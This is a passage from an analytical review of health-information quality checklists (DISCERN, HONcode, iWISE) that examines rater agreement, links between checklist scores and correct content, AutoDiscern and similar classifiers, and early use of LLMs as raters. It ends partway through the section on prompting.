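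Agreement tends to be better when criteria are precisely defined. In *Usability of quality measures for online health information*, Bernstam, Sagaram and colleagues (2005) had two raters apply 22 common criteria to 42 websites about alternative medicine. At first the raters agreed poorly on eight criteria. The researchers then defined each criterion, reduced the number of possible answers and specified where on a site to look. Agreement then reached 0.6 or more for 18 of the 22 criteria. Because the researchers made all three changes together, it is unclear which helped most.

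### Rewriting the guidelines

In *Improving the Reliability of Health Information Credibility Assessments*, Fernández-Pichel, Meyer and colleagues (2023) identified causes of disagreement among raters and tried to remove them. They started with guidelines from the Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a research programme that tests search engines. Under these guidelines, raters place each web page at one of three levels of credibility.

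Four of the researchers independently rated 12 randomly chosen health pages. Kappa, with linear weights, ranged from 0.25 to 0.79 between pairs of raters, with a median of 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha for all four was 0.60, below his minimum of 0.667. The raters then compared their judgements and found three causes:

- The guidelines were a list of 13 unnumbered points, some of which covered several things at once, so raters could not always tell which point had decided their answer.
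- Nothing marked the boundaries between low, medium and high credibility, and each rater had to decide how much each point mattered.
- The guidelines explained credibility through terms that were just as vague, such as "trustworthiness" and "authoritativeness".

The researchers replaced the list with six rules in a flowchart, each of which leads to a score of 0, 1 or 2. The rater considers them in this order:

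1. A scientific paper, or a page from a medical publisher, hospital, clinic, government or university, gets a 2.
2. A page that exists for advertising or marketing gets a 0.
3. A page by a qualified author gets a 1.
4. A page that cites medical publications or laboratory studies gets a 1.
5. A page gets a 0 if a non-expert gives advice without proper citations, or if its claims contradict well-known medical consensus. These are two separate rules.

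When the same four people rated the same 12 pages again, alpha rose to 0.88. They had used these pages to write the rules, so they also rated 12 new pages, and alpha was 0.93.

Agreement was lower when four colleagues who had not helped write the rules also rated pages. Alpha for all eight raters was 0.72, and kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.18 to 1. One of the four had a 15-minute conversation about the rules beforehand and agreed with the researchers more closely than the other three did. This is encouraging, but only one person was trained this way.

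Raters also had to record which rule they had used. Alpha for the choice of rule was 0.77 among the researchers and 0.51 once the newcomers were included, so people sometimes gave the same score for different reasons. These records also helped explain why scores differed. For instance, some dentists' websites had articles next to an invitation to book an appointment. Raters who saw the articles as advertising gave them a 0, while those who saw them as an expert's work gave them a 1.

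The new rules are clearer, but they also change what raters judge. Raters using the old guidelines had to decide whether a page deserved trust, whereas now they can often stop once they know who published it. The publisher rule accounted for 38% of decisions. Charnock, by contrast, tells DISCERN raters to ignore the author's reputation. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how well their scores reflect a page's credibility.

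### Why chatbot studies report higher agreement

Recent studies of chatbot answers often report ICCs of 0.75 to 0.9. In Pu and colleagues' study, two anaesthetists rated 165 answers to parents' questions and reached 0.78 on DISCERN. In Huang and colleagues' study, obstetricians reached 0.79 on 135 answers about depression during and after pregnancy. *Reliability and readability of five AI chatbots for concussion health advice* reports 0.87, and three clinicians reached 0.95 in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*.

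All of these figures are well above the DISCERN panel's 0.53. Some studies of web pages report equally high agreement, so AI-generated text is not necessarily easier to rate. Günzerodt and colleagues, for example, report 0.876. *Mapping the quality of Norwegian health information* covers 1,948 online materials on 64 topics and reports an average agreement coefficient of 0.89.

A better explanation is that the 1999 figure is for one question, whereas the newer DISCERN figures are mostly for totals. If a second rater gave the Northfield leaflet one point more on Questions 2, 4 and 9 and one point less on Questions 3, 14 and 15, the raters would disagree on six of the 15 questions, but both totals would be 56. McCool and colleagues' results show the same effect in real ratings, with an ICC of 0.81 for DISCERN totals but an average kappa of 0.59 for individual questions. The comparison is reasonably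 fair because kappa with quadratic weights behaves much like an ICC.

*Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, on perforated stomach ulcers, reports better agreement between raters on a modified DISCERN than on the Global Quality Score. It gives the same explanation, that the modified DISCERN averages eight items while the Global Quality Score is a single judgement. But Pu and colleagues found better agreement on the Global Quality Score (0.88) than on DISCERN, as did Huang and colleagues (0.85). The ICC of 0.365 in the lung cancer study was also for a modified DISCERN score.

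Total scores also don't show where raters disagreed. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, four evaluators each gave every answer about knee pain a total DISCERN score, and its dataset contains these totals. Günzerodt and colleagues did not keep their item scores, so they can't tell which questions caused the differences between pages.

Averaging several raters' scores raises the ICC further, because individual errors partly cancel out. If one rater's ICC is r, the ICC for the average of k raters is

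k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.65 for a single rater and 0.90 for the average of all five. For DISCERN, it was 0.84 and 0.96. Both pairs fit the Spearman-Brown formula. The higher figure measures how reliable the averaged score is, so a study that reports only that figure doesn't show how far two raters agree.

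Some of the high figures are for single raters, so averaging cannot explain them. These include the 0.84 for DISCERN in the kidney study and Günzerodt and colleagues' 0.876. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, agreement among three paediatricians on modified DISCERN was 0.964 for a single rater and 0.988 for the average of all three. Pu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do not state which kind of figure they calculated. If Pu and colleagues' 0.78 for DISCERN is for the average of two raters, the single-rater figure would be about 0.64.

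Another possible reason is that the raters are often two specialists in the same field, who may share habits of judgement. The evidence for this is mixed. Craigie and colleagues asked five doctors from one specialist unit to rate 18 discussions in an online patient group on a six-point scale the doctors had designed themselves. Kappa for the opening messages was 0.024, practically no agreement beyond chance. This kappa was unweighted, which is harsh for a six-point scale, but a statistic that takes account of order also showed little agreement. Working together evidently does not ensure agreement, and Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' results suggest that working out the rules together helps more, since agreement fell when colleagues from the same research group joined in.

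The ICC also rises when the texts being rated differ widely. In the informed consent study, Gemini's answers averaged 72 points on DISCERN and DeepSeek's averaged 47, so the clinicians could disagree by several points and still rank the answers alike. Agreement on the JAMA benchmarks can be high simply because the scoring is easy. In Pu and colleagues' study, the ICC was 0.94, but every ChatGPT and DeepSeek answer scored 0 out of 4 and every Perplexity answer scored 1, and raters rarely had to do more than notice whether an answer had references.

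The studies therefore support two explanations well, totals and averaging, and give weaker support to the idea that colleagues judge alike. None of them varied these factors one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### Why agreement is not correctness

All of these statistics compare raters with each other, not with the medical evidence. If the Northfield leaflet said that most colds clear up within two days instead of ten, two careful raters would still both give it a 5 for describing the outcome without treatment. Günzerodt and colleagues likewise say that their ICC shows their ratings are reproducible, not that their instrument is valid.

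Poor agreement between raters limits how closely scores can correlate with accuracy. If raters' random errors account for half of the variation in scores, the ICC is 0.5, and the correlation cannot be expected to exceed about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Better agreement raises this maximum, but the actual correlation may still be zero.

Efforts to improve agreement can also make a checklist less informative about accuracy. Walji and colleagues point out that it is easier to check whether a page names its author than whether the author is qualified. A designer who keeps only the questions that raters answer consistently will tend to keep the easier kind. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' flowchart has a similar weakness. Its only rule about whether a page's claims are true comes in the last step, after a hospital or university page has already received the top score, and no rater ever used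 that rule.

Walji and colleagues took 15 criteria that raters had applied consistently in earlier work and tested whether they could identify dangerous sites among 150 websites about ginseng, ginkgo and St John's wort. A quarter of the sites contained statements that could lead to physical harm, and the sites that met more of the criteria were no safer than the rest.

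## Whether high scores go with correct information

Walji and colleagues tested a narrow case, harmful statements on sites about three herbal remedies. People who treat a checklist score as evidence of reliability assume more broadly that, on ordinary health topics, pages with higher scores are correct more often. The study behind iWISE, the seven-item checklist for laypeople, is probably the most direct test of this assumption. Griebler and colleagues compared draft items with the correctness of 100 German-language web pages.

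The team started with 1,740 items from older checklists and related documents, then dropped unsuitable items and merged similar ones, leaving 449. Eight researchers rated these for relevance and ease of use, and the team kept 46. Six specialists in patient communication and health information rated the list twice and suggested six additions. The team then chose 23 items and simplified their wording with help from lay users. Two researchers applied all 23 to each of the 100 pages.

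### How the researchers measured correctness

The pages answer ten questions about treatments, with ten pages for each question. The questions include whether vitamin C helps with a cold, whether arthroscopy (keyhole surgery on a joint) helps with osteoarthritis, and whether omega-3 fatty acids prevent cardiovascular disease. The fullest account of the method is in the preprint, *Info without Side Effects (iWISE)* (Griebler, Kien and colleagues, 2024). The researchers judged each page in four steps:

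1. They took the actual strength of the evidence from Medizin transparent, which had reviewed each question within the previous year, and placed it on a scale from −3 to 3. A 3 means strong evidence that the treatment works, a −3 means strong evidence that it does not, and a 0 means too little evidence to tell.
2. Two of them independently placed the page's claim on the same scale. A page gets a 3 if it expresses no doubt that the treatment works, a 2 if it calls the treatment probably effective, a 1 if it suggests that the treatment may or could work, and a 0 if it presents the question as open. Negative numbers do the same for claims that a treatment doesn't work.
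3. They calculated the gap between the two numbers, which can be anything from 0 to 6. A page with a gap of 0 or 1 counts as correct, and a page with a larger gap counts as incorrect.
4. If the actual strength is 0, they made an exception. The page counts as correct only if its claim is also 0.

They added the exception because many alternative treatments have a reputation for being possibly effective although they lack both proof and plausibility.

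According to the Northfield leaflet, adults who take vitamin C every day have slightly shorter colds. This wording expresses no doubt, so the claim would be a 3. The table shows how it and two more cautious wordings would fare if the evidence were moderate, weak or insufficient.

| Actual strength | Wording | Claimed strength | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Vitamin C shortens colds | 3 | 1 | Correct |
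| 1 | Vitamin C shortens colds | 3 | 2 | Incorrect |
| 1 | It is unclear whether vitamin C shortens colds | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| 0 | Vitamin C may shorten colds | 1 | 1 | Incorrect, by the exception |
| 0 | It is unclear whether vitamin C shortens colds | 0 | 0 | Correct |

This measure is stricter than a search for false statements, because a page can fail for overconfidence alone. It is also narrower, because it covers only one claim per page. A page with the right answer about vitamin C and colds could pass and still recommend a dangerous dose. The researchers tried to find about equal numbers of correct and incorrect pages, but only 37 of the 100 were correct.

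### Which items predicted correctness

For each item, the researchers estimated a regression coefficient. A positive coefficient means pages that met the item were more likely to be correct. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 corresponds to double the odds. If a page had a 30% chance of being correct, doubling the odds would raise it to about 46%. The coefficient for balance, 1.12, corresponds to roughly triple the odds, which would raise the same 30% chance to 57%.

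The table shows nine of the 23 items in order of their coefficients. The last two columns give the agreement (Fleiss' kappa) among 20 lay users who rated 15 of the pages, and whether the item is in the final checklist.

| Item | Coefficient (96% interval) | Lay agreement | In iWISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target group is clear | 0.24 (−0.23 to 0.68) | 0.09 | No |
| Date of creation or update | 0.68 (0.21 to 1.16) | 0.67 | Yes |
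| Detailed sources | 0.69 (0.16 to 1.20) | 0.62 | Yes |
| No advertising | 0.82 (0.22 to 1.44) | 0.50 | Yes |
| How well science supports the facts | 0.87 (0.40 to 1.34) | 0.30 | Yes |
| Balanced presentation | 1.12 (0.57 to 1.66) | 0.30 | Yes |
| Quality seal | 1.16 (0.27 to 2.06) | 0.39 | No |
| Method of compilation | 1.49 (0.49 to 2.53) | 0.22 | No |
| Involvement of readers | 3.39 (1.57 to 5.70) | 0.02 | No |

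Lay users agreed least on some of the most predictive items. A date or a list of references is easy to spot, but careless publishers can provide these too. Users have to judge for themselves whether the information is balanced, and they have to search for how it was compiled, often on a separate "About us" page. Eight of the 20 lay users found the item on compilation difficult. The designers of a checklist for the public therefore have to give up some predictive power to get consistent answers. Griebler and colleagues dropped the three items with the highest coefficients but kept balance, which more than half of the lay users considered especially important.

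The pattern has exceptions, such as the item on the target group, which did badly on both measures. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the data don't establish that balance predicts correctness better than sources do. The item on reader involvement is the least informative, because only eight pages met it. Its very high coefficient suggests that all eight were correct. Its low kappa may be partly due to how few pages met it, since the researchers themselves agreed on 97 of the 100 pages.

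Some of the predictive items also overlap with the measure of correctness. When the evidence is insufficient, a page is correct only if it presents the question as open, which also does much to indicate how well science supports its claims. Two of the six researchers who applied the checklist had also judged how strongly each page stated its claim. If they remembered that a page exaggerated, they may have been more likely to call it unbalanced.

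Another problem is that the item on seals gives the International Fact Checking Network as an example of a reliable seal, and Medizin transparent, which supplied the correct answers, belongs to that network. If any of its pages were among the 100, they would have met the item and been correct by definition.

### The 99.9% figure

Griebler and colleagues report that a page meeting all seven items of the final checklist has a 99.9% probability of being correct, which the abstract rounds to "nearly 100%", and that a page meeting none has a 20.4% probability. There are several reasons to doubt that the first figure justifies trusting a high score.

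The main text gives no count of pages that met all seven items. Only 37 pages were correct, so the best possible outcome would be that all 37 met the seven items and no incorrect page did. Even that would not establish that 99.9% of pages meeting all seven items are correct. If the true rate were 92%, all 37 pages would still be correct about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate below 99.9% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 such pages, all correct.

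Griebler and colleagues also used the same 100 pages to choose the checklist's items and to test them. They tried several combinations before settling on seven items, and a combination that suits one set of pages will usually do less well on another. They acknowledge that a larger and more varied set of pages might have led to a somewhat different checklist. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, by contrast, checked their revised credibility rules on new pages.

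The statistical model raises a further difficulty. In the preprint, Griebler and colleagues give a formula that amounts to this:

log odds that a page is correct = a + b × answer

Here "answer" is the page's rating on one item, b is that item's coefficient, and a is the same for all items. The formula implies a data set with one row for each combination of page and item. If all 23 items were included, that makes 2,300 rows, with each page's verdict repeated 23 times. The formula has no term for the page or the health question, so it treats the rows as independent even though they come from 100 pages on ten questions. The published intervals may therefore be too narrow.

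Each row contains the answer to a single item, so the model also estimates each coefficient without accounting for the other items. Adding the coefficients can therefore count the same evidence twice. Suppose that every page has either both a reference list and a date or neither. The two items would have the same coefficient, say 0.7. A page that met both would be no more likely to be correct than 0.7 implies, because the date adds no information beyond the reference list.

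The coefficients of the seven final items add up to 5.52, so meeting all seven multiplies the odds by about 250. This raises a probability of 20.4% to 98.5%. Griebler and colleagues must have reached 99.9% by some other calculation, which they do not explain in the main text. Still, a model can add up coefficients this way and give a probability near 100% even if no page in the data met all seven items.

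Finally, the 99.9% figure applies to the researchers' ratings, which two people made independently and then reconciled. Griebler and colleagues warn that the probabilities hold only if users mark the items correctly. On three of the seven items (balance, technical terms and scientific support), lay users' kappa was 0.30 or less. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that several items are associated with correct information on pages about treatments, but 99.9% is not a reliable estimate of how often a page with full marks is correct.

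### Earlier tests against medical guidelines

Other researchers had compared checklist scores with medical content long before iWISE, with mixed results. The strongest support for DISCERN comes from Griffiths and Christensen's *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (2005). They selected 24 websites about depression and counted how many of 20 statements from an Oxford treatment guideline each site correctly endorsed. Two other health professionals and three people with a history of depression rated the same sites with DISCERN.

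The professionals' DISCERN totals had a correlation of 0.80 with the guideline score, and the consumers' totals 0.62. With only 24 sites, the 95% interval for the consumers' correlation is wide, from about 0.29 to 0.82. Griffiths and Christensen warn that with a correlation of this size, users will still accept some poor sites and reject some good ones. Google's PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a site, correlated with the guideline score almost as strongly as the consumers' totals did, at 0.59.

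The correlation with the guideline score varied greatly between questions. It was highest for Question 3, on relevance, in both groups (0.88 for professionals and 0.68 for consumers). Answering this question partly involves judging whether the treatment recommendations are realistic or appropriate, so an expert on depression can use medical knowledge. The correlation was lowest for Question 5, on dates (0.37 and 0.18), and was not statistically significant in either group. A visible date did predict correctness in the iWISE study, but that item covers only when the page was created or updated, whereas the DISCERN question also covers the dates of the sources.

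In a larger study, *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002) examined 121 websites on five topics, including ankle sprain and emergency contraception. They checked whether each site disclosed its source, its date and the level of evidence behind its information, then measured what share of the statements in a published guideline the site covered. Sites that met these transparency criteria tended to cover more, but the correlations were slight or at best moderate. One reason may be that 93% of the sites disclosed their source, so few were left for comparison.

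Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, tested individual features on 100 pages about fever in children. Three were associated with accuracy: the HONcode logo, an organisation's web domain and a copyright notice. A named author and medical credentials were not, and missing dates and advertising did not indicate inaccuracy. Griffiths and Christensen likewise found no significant difference between sites that promoted products and those that did not. The absence of advertising was a better indicator of accuracy in the iWISE study, perhaps because its questions included vitamin C and omega-3, which companies sell directly to the public.

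In all three studies, a page could lose marks for accuracy by leaving something out. A long, thorough page therefore has an advantage on the accuracy measure as well as on DISCERN, which rewards coverage of benefits, risks and alternatives. Some of the correlation may reflect thoroughness rather than freedom from error.

Studies that counted wrong or harmful statements have been less favourable. One is the study of herbal remedies by Walji and colleagues, which had a null result. *Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008), a study of breast cancer pages, concludes that the usual criteria do not identify inaccurate information. The subject of a page was much more informative, since the odds of an inaccuracy were 15.6 times as high on pages that discussed complementary or alternative medicine. The first author, Elmer Bernstam, said of the advice to look for credentials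 and affiliations that "none of this ensures accuracy" (Medical Xpress, 2008).

These null results are too weak to show that the criteria are useless. The breast cancer study found inaccurate statements on only 18 sites, and with so few, a criterion that doubles the odds of being correct can easily go undetected. Zun, Downey and Brown, in *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web*, report no correlation between credentials and accuracy on 12 popular health sites, but none of the 12 contained any inaccurate information, so the study could not test whether credentials predict accuracy. It could test only whether they predict completeness, and that correlation was −0.385 and not significant.

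### Comparing one checklist with another

Many papers support a checklist by showing that it agrees with another. *From quality to clarity*, on septic arthritis (a joint infection), reports that websites with HONcode certification had higher DISCERN and JAMA scores, and concludes that the certification is a dependable indicator. *Quality of Web-based Information for the 10 Most Common Fractures* suggests that doctors should recommend HONcode-certified sites because these had higher quality ratings. *A Dose of Clarity*, on steroid injections for the knee, associates high DISCERN and JAMA scores with high-quality scientific content.

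Ratings from HONcode, DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks can be expected to agree, because all three check whether a publisher names its sources. In *Growing Taller without Hormones?*, a study of 51 websites about limb-lengthening surgery, the correlation between DISCERN and JAMA scores was 0.83, but it could have been just as high if every site had given the wrong advice.

### Why disclosure can indicate correctness

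If disclosure is correlated with correctness, the most likely reason is that both depend on the producer. An organisation with medical staff, an editor and a reputation to protect is more likely to check its claims, and also to list its sources and update its pages. Citing sources may also improve accuracy directly, since an author who looks up a trial to cite it may discover that it doesn't support the claim.

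Features unrelated to medicine provide some evidence for this explanation. In Griffiths and Christensen's sample, sites with a privacy policy averaged 6.4 out of 20 on the guideline score, and sites without one averaged 1.9. A privacy policy cannot improve advice about depression, but sites run by organisations averaged 6.1 and sites run by individuals 1.5, and they suggest that organisations may be more likely both to write good content and to post such policies. The copyright notice in Fallis and Frické's study may have predicted accuracy for the same reason. The HONcode logo may have done so too, because publishers had to apply for it.

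An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a group of careful producers and a group of careless producers each publish 100 pages. Of the careful group's pages, 60% are correct and 80% have references. Of the careless group's pages, 20% are correct and 40% have references. Within each group, pages with references are no more likely to be correct than pages without them.

| | Pages | Correct |
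|---|---|---|
| Careful producers, with references | 80 | 48 |
| Careless producers, with references | 40 | 8 |
| All pages with references | 120 | 56 (47%) |
| Careful producers, without references | 20 | 12 |
| Careless producers, without references | 60 | 12 |
| All pages without references | 80 | 24 (30%) |

Pages with references have roughly twice the odds of being correct, similar to the increase for detailed sources in the iWISE study. References are a useful sign of correctness only because careful producers provide them more often, not because they make a page more accurate.

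That difference can disappear. The NESS (2008), a sceptics' organisation, predicted in a blog post about the breast cancer study that website authors would learn to look reliable, just as they had learned to manipulate search engines. Adding references without checking anything takes little effort, and even less for an LLM. If the careless producers in the example put references on 80% of their pages, 40% of pages with references would be correct, the same as for pages without them.

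## Classifiers trained on human ratings

Every score discussed so far came from a person who read the page, which is far too slow for the whole web. Researchers first automated checklists by collecting human scores and training a classifier for each criterion. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, here pages that people have already passed or failed. Researchers now usually skip the training and give the criteria to an LLM in a prompt. *Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models* (2025), for example, tried this with DISCERN and twenty models. The older classifiers' results are still useful because they show how easily a high accuracy can mislead.

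### Automated HONcode detection

When reviewers at the Health on the Net Foundation certified a website, they saved the passages that showed compliance with each principle. Boyer and Dolamic (2014), in *Feasibility of automated detection of HONcode conformity for health-related websites*, used between 872 and 2,861 of these passages per criterion as examples of compliance. They had no examples of failure, since a missing privacy policy leaves no text to save, so they used passages about the other criteria instead.

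Dates looked easy to identify in these passages. Even a simple classifier that used only single words found about 94% of the date passages (recall), and about 94% of its date labels were correct (precision).

The classifiers performed worse on whole websites. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* (2015), Boyer and Dolamic compared them with a senior reviewer on 27 sites. The reviewer found dates on 21 sites, but the date classifier found them on only five of those. It had processed each web page as a whole, and a date is often one short line among many. When the researchers ran it on each sentence separately, it found dates on 20 of the 21 sites, but it also reported dates on all six sites that had none. It was therefore right about 20 of the 27 sites, while a program that always reported a date would have been right about 21.

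Some of the errors had simple causes. The software ignored numbers, so it missed dates such as 07/07/2012 unless they had words beside them. For privacy, the reviewer also checked whether the site followed its own policy, for instance on cookies, but the classifier had only the policy's wording.

### How AutoDiscern works

Kinkead, Allam and Krauthammer (2020), in *AutoDiscern*, applied a neural network to Brief DISCERN. Two master's students trained for two months and then scored 269 web pages about treatments for breast cancer, arthritis and depression. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.61 to 0.91. The researchers dropped Question 13, on quality of life, because agreement was low.

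For the remaining five questions, Kinkead and colleagues counted scores of 3 to 5 as a pass and scores of 1 or 2 as a fail. The Northfield leaflet would pass all five, although it has only one reference and lists no risks for paracetamol. A classifier trained on these labels cannot learn to distinguish a partial answer from a full one.

They trained a separate network for each question. It processes a page in five steps:

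1. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The researchers tried BERT, a general model, and BioBERT, a version for biomedical text.
2. A sentence encoder runs through the words forwards and backwards and condenses them into one list of numbers for the sentence.
3. A document encoder runs through the sentences in the same way and adjusts each one's numbers to reflect the sentences around it.
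4. An attention layer gives each sentence a weight and uses the weights to average the sentences into one list for the page.
5. A final layer turns this list into the probability that the page passes. Above 0.5, the page counts as a pass.

The attention layer first gives each sentence a relevance score, using a rule that the network learns in training. The weights then follow from this formula:

weight of a sentence = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all sentences)

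The pages averaged about 130 sentences, and a single sentence may decide whether a page passes the question on dates. In a plain average, that sentence would get a weight of 1/130, or 0.008. With softmax weighting, if its relevance score is 6 and every other sentence scores 0, its weight is e^6 ÷ (e^6 + 129), or 0.76.

With BioBERT, the attention layer raised the average F1 score from 0.70 to 0.74. F1 combines precision and recall, and the version in this study gives passes and fails equal weight, even when one is rare.

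### Comparison with always giving the commoner answer

Kinkead and colleagues trained the network on four-fifths of the pages and tested it on the rest, repeating this for five rounds. Its accuracy averaged 81%, compared with 94% for the human raters.

Accuracy means little without the share of pages that passed. Only about 14% of the pages passed on sources, so a program that fails every page would be right about 86% of the time. The first two columns of figures in the table were calculated from the share of passing pages that the paper gives for each topic. The other columns show the published accuracies for the BioBERT version.

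| Question | Always the commoner answer | Commoner answer for each topic | AutoDiscern, all pages | AutoDiscern, most certain 80% | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Sources | 86% | 86% | 84% | 87% | 96% |
| 5. Dates | 77% | 77% | 83% | 87% | 88% |
| 9. How treatment works | 54% | 68% | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| 10. Benefits | 77% | 77% | 77% | 83% | 95% |
| 11. Risks | 64% | 71% | 81% | 91% | 97% |
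| Average | 71% | 76% | 81% | 86% | 94% |

AutoDiscern did slightly worse on sources than a baseline that always gives the same answer, and no better on benefits. It beat the baseline most clearly on risks and on how treatments work.

Accuracy alone understates the network's performance on sources, because a program that fails every page never finds one with good sources. Such a program would have an F1 of 0.46, while AutoDiscern's was 0.80. The network therefore probably did learn to detect sources, but it is unclear how well, because the published figures are inconsistent. With so few passing pages, the reported precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.80 would require an accuracy above 90%, but the reported accuracy is 84%. On benefits, the network's F1 was 0.54, compared with 0.43 for a program that passes every page, so it had learned little.

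Part of the gain on other questions may come from recognising the illness. 85% of the breast cancer pages made clear how treatments work, but only 28% of the arthritis pages did. A program given only the topic could use this difference to reach 68%. All three illnesses appeared in both the training and the test pages, so the results don't show how AutoDiscern would do on pages about other illnesses, such as diabetes.

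The students' accuracy of 94% is also inflated, because Kinkead and colleagues compared each student with the average of both students' scores. If one student gives a page a 1 for risks and the other gives it a 4, the average is 2.5, and one of them agrees with it whether 2.5 counts as a pass or a fail. Each disagreement about passing or failing therefore produces only one error between the two students. An accuracy of 94% means that they disagreed on roughly 13% of pages and agreed on 87%. On dates, they agreed on only about 76%. AutoDiscern's scores were not part of the average, so 87% is a fairer comparison for its 81%.

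The paper also calls AutoDiscern competitive with Health on the Net's reviewers. The reviewers agreed 81% of the time on three criteria, and AutoDiscern averaged 83% on three similar ones. But the reviewers rated different websites from the ones AutoDiscern rated, and one of the three comparisons pairs HONcode's criterion on justifying claims with DISCERN's question on risks.

### Abstaining on uncertain pages

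AutoDiscern produces a probability, so Kinkead and colleagues could withhold its answer when the probability was too close to 0.5. When it answered for 80% of pages (80% coverage), the average accuracy rose from 81% to 86%.

The network classifies about 81 of 100 pages correctly. When the 20 pages it is least certain about are set aside, it gets about 69 of the remaining 80 right, so it was right on only about 12 of those 20, little better than a coin toss. If a person rated those 20 pages with 94% accuracy, the total would rise to about 88. The researchers suggest using the classifier this way, which is sensible.

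The arrangement saves less work when a page needs answers to the whole checklist. The network abstains on each question separately, so it may answer four questions about a page and not the fifth. If its abstentions on the five questions were independent, only about a third of pages would get all five answers (0.8^5 = 0.33).

The improvement on benefits is probably not real. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, but the average recall for passes and fails rose only from 0.54 to 0.55, and passing every page would give 0.50. Accuracy most likely rose because a smaller share of the remaining pages were fails, so guessing "pass" was right more often.

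### What the attention weights reveal

Kinkead and colleagues list the sentences with the highest attention weights on the pages where the network was most certain. For sources, these were mostly fragments of references, such as journal names and page numbers. For dates, they included "Review Date" and "Last Revised" lines, but also "All rights reserved", which usually appears near a year.

These clues are reasonable but superficial. A review date alone earns only a partial score, but that score can be a 3, which counts as a pass here, so training did little to make the network learn anything more demanding.

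The signs for treatment information were weaker. For risks, several of the top sentences were headings or questions such as "Side effects." and "What Are the Risks?" For benefits, they included "Treating early breast cancer", which doesn't mention a benefit. A heading about side effects normally has side effects listed under it, so relying on such headings works on ordinary pages, but a publisher could exploit this by adding the heading and writing almost nothing below it.

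The weights only partly explain the network's answers, however. The document encoder has already mixed in information from neighbouring sentences, so a heading's weight may partly reflect the list that follows it. The researchers also show only the most confident cases. LLMs may rely on surface signs too, which *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) suggests is why they agreed less with people on the complex items of a checklist for research papers.

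### Harder criteria for health news

*Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles* (Afsana, Kabir and colleagues, 2020) used more demanding criteria. Its 1,720 articles came from HealthNewsReview.org, a website whose reviewers graded news stories and press releases on ten questions. These included whether a story adequately quantified the benefits, whether it reflected the quality of the evidence, and whether it engaged in "disease-mongering", such as presenting a common complaint as a serious disease.

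The researchers extracted 53,012 features, mostly counts of individual words, and kept those most closely related to the reviewers' grades. Their best classifier was 84% to 90% accurate, apparently better than AutoDiscern on a harder task.

The classifier was about 90% accurate on both costs and disease-mongering. Always giving the more common answer would score roughly 79% on costs and 88% on disease-mongering, so the classifier had learned much more about costs. Words such as "dollars" and "insurance" indicate that a story discusses costs, but no similar vocabulary indicates that it exaggerates a disease. The strongest features for disease-mongering included "dry eye" and "anesthesiologists", which probably come from a few particular stories.

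The strongest features for benefits included "percent" and "compared", which make sense, but also "Reuters", "Thomson" and "trust principles". "Trust" probably comes from the standard notice about the Thomson Reuters Trust Principles at the foot of the agency's stories, although Afsana and colleagues interpret it as relevant to explaining benefits. If Reuters journalists usually quantified benefits, the classifier could do well by detecting Reuters stories.

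It is also unclear whether the researchers selected the features before they separated the test articles from the training articles. If they did, the accuracies are too high. About 2,650 of the 53,012 features would pass a 5% significance test by chance, and selecting features using the test articles gives the classifier an advantage it would not have on new articles.

Two later studies of stories from the same website had weaker results. Al-Jefri, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Identification of Information Quality Metrics in Health News Stories*, set aside a tenth of their 1,333 stories for the final test. They found that adding too many features improved results on the training stories but not on others. Their best F1 was 82%, and they thought several criteria were not ready to be automated. They report that two of the website's reviewers agreed on only 74% of ratings in a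 trial of 30 stories, so the labels were uncertain.

Liu, Alsghaier and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Interpretation of a Criteria-Driven System*, measured how often a classifier ranks a randomly chosen passing story above a failing one. They got 0.88 for costs, 0.76 for harms and 0.73 for conflicts of interest, where guessing would give 0.50. They attribute Afsana and colleagues' better results than Al-Jefri's to the larger number of features, but the feature selection method could also explain the difference.

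### From training to prompting

A trained classifier needs a new set of human ratings for every checklist, whereas an LLM can start from the checklist's questions alone. But LLMs used this way performed worse at first. *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications* cites evidence that GPT models given one example or none did worse than trained BERT classifiers on biomedical texts.

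The difference has since become small. *Zero-shot interpretable biomedical literature appraisal* (2026) compared GPT-4o and a trained classifier against human judgements of clinical trial methods in 800 articles. On a correlation measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.43 with the full text and the trained classifier scored 0.47. With only the title and abstract, the GPT models scored 0.10 or less.

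## Language models as raters

To have an LLM rate a text, a researcher gives it the text and a checklist question and asks for a score from 1 to 5, which it returns within seconds. Clinicians tried this soon after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023, Golan, Ripps and colleagues had ChatGPT score nine web pages about shock wave therapy for erectile dysfunction that three people had already rated with DISCERN (*ChatGPT's Ability to Assess Quality and Readability of Online Medical Information*).

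### Writing the prompt

Golan and colleagues pasted the text of each page into ChatGPT, followed by all 16 DISCERN questions, and told it to reply with numbers only. They did not include the handbook's hints or examples. They ran the prompt three times per page, in a new chat each time.

Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, gave ChatGPT the addresses of 75 websites on type 2 diabetes and asked for a total DISCERN score out of 80 for each. Their prompt did not include the DISCERN questions or ask for a score on each one. Readers therefore cannot tell on which questions a website lost marks, or whether ChatGPT went through the questions at all.

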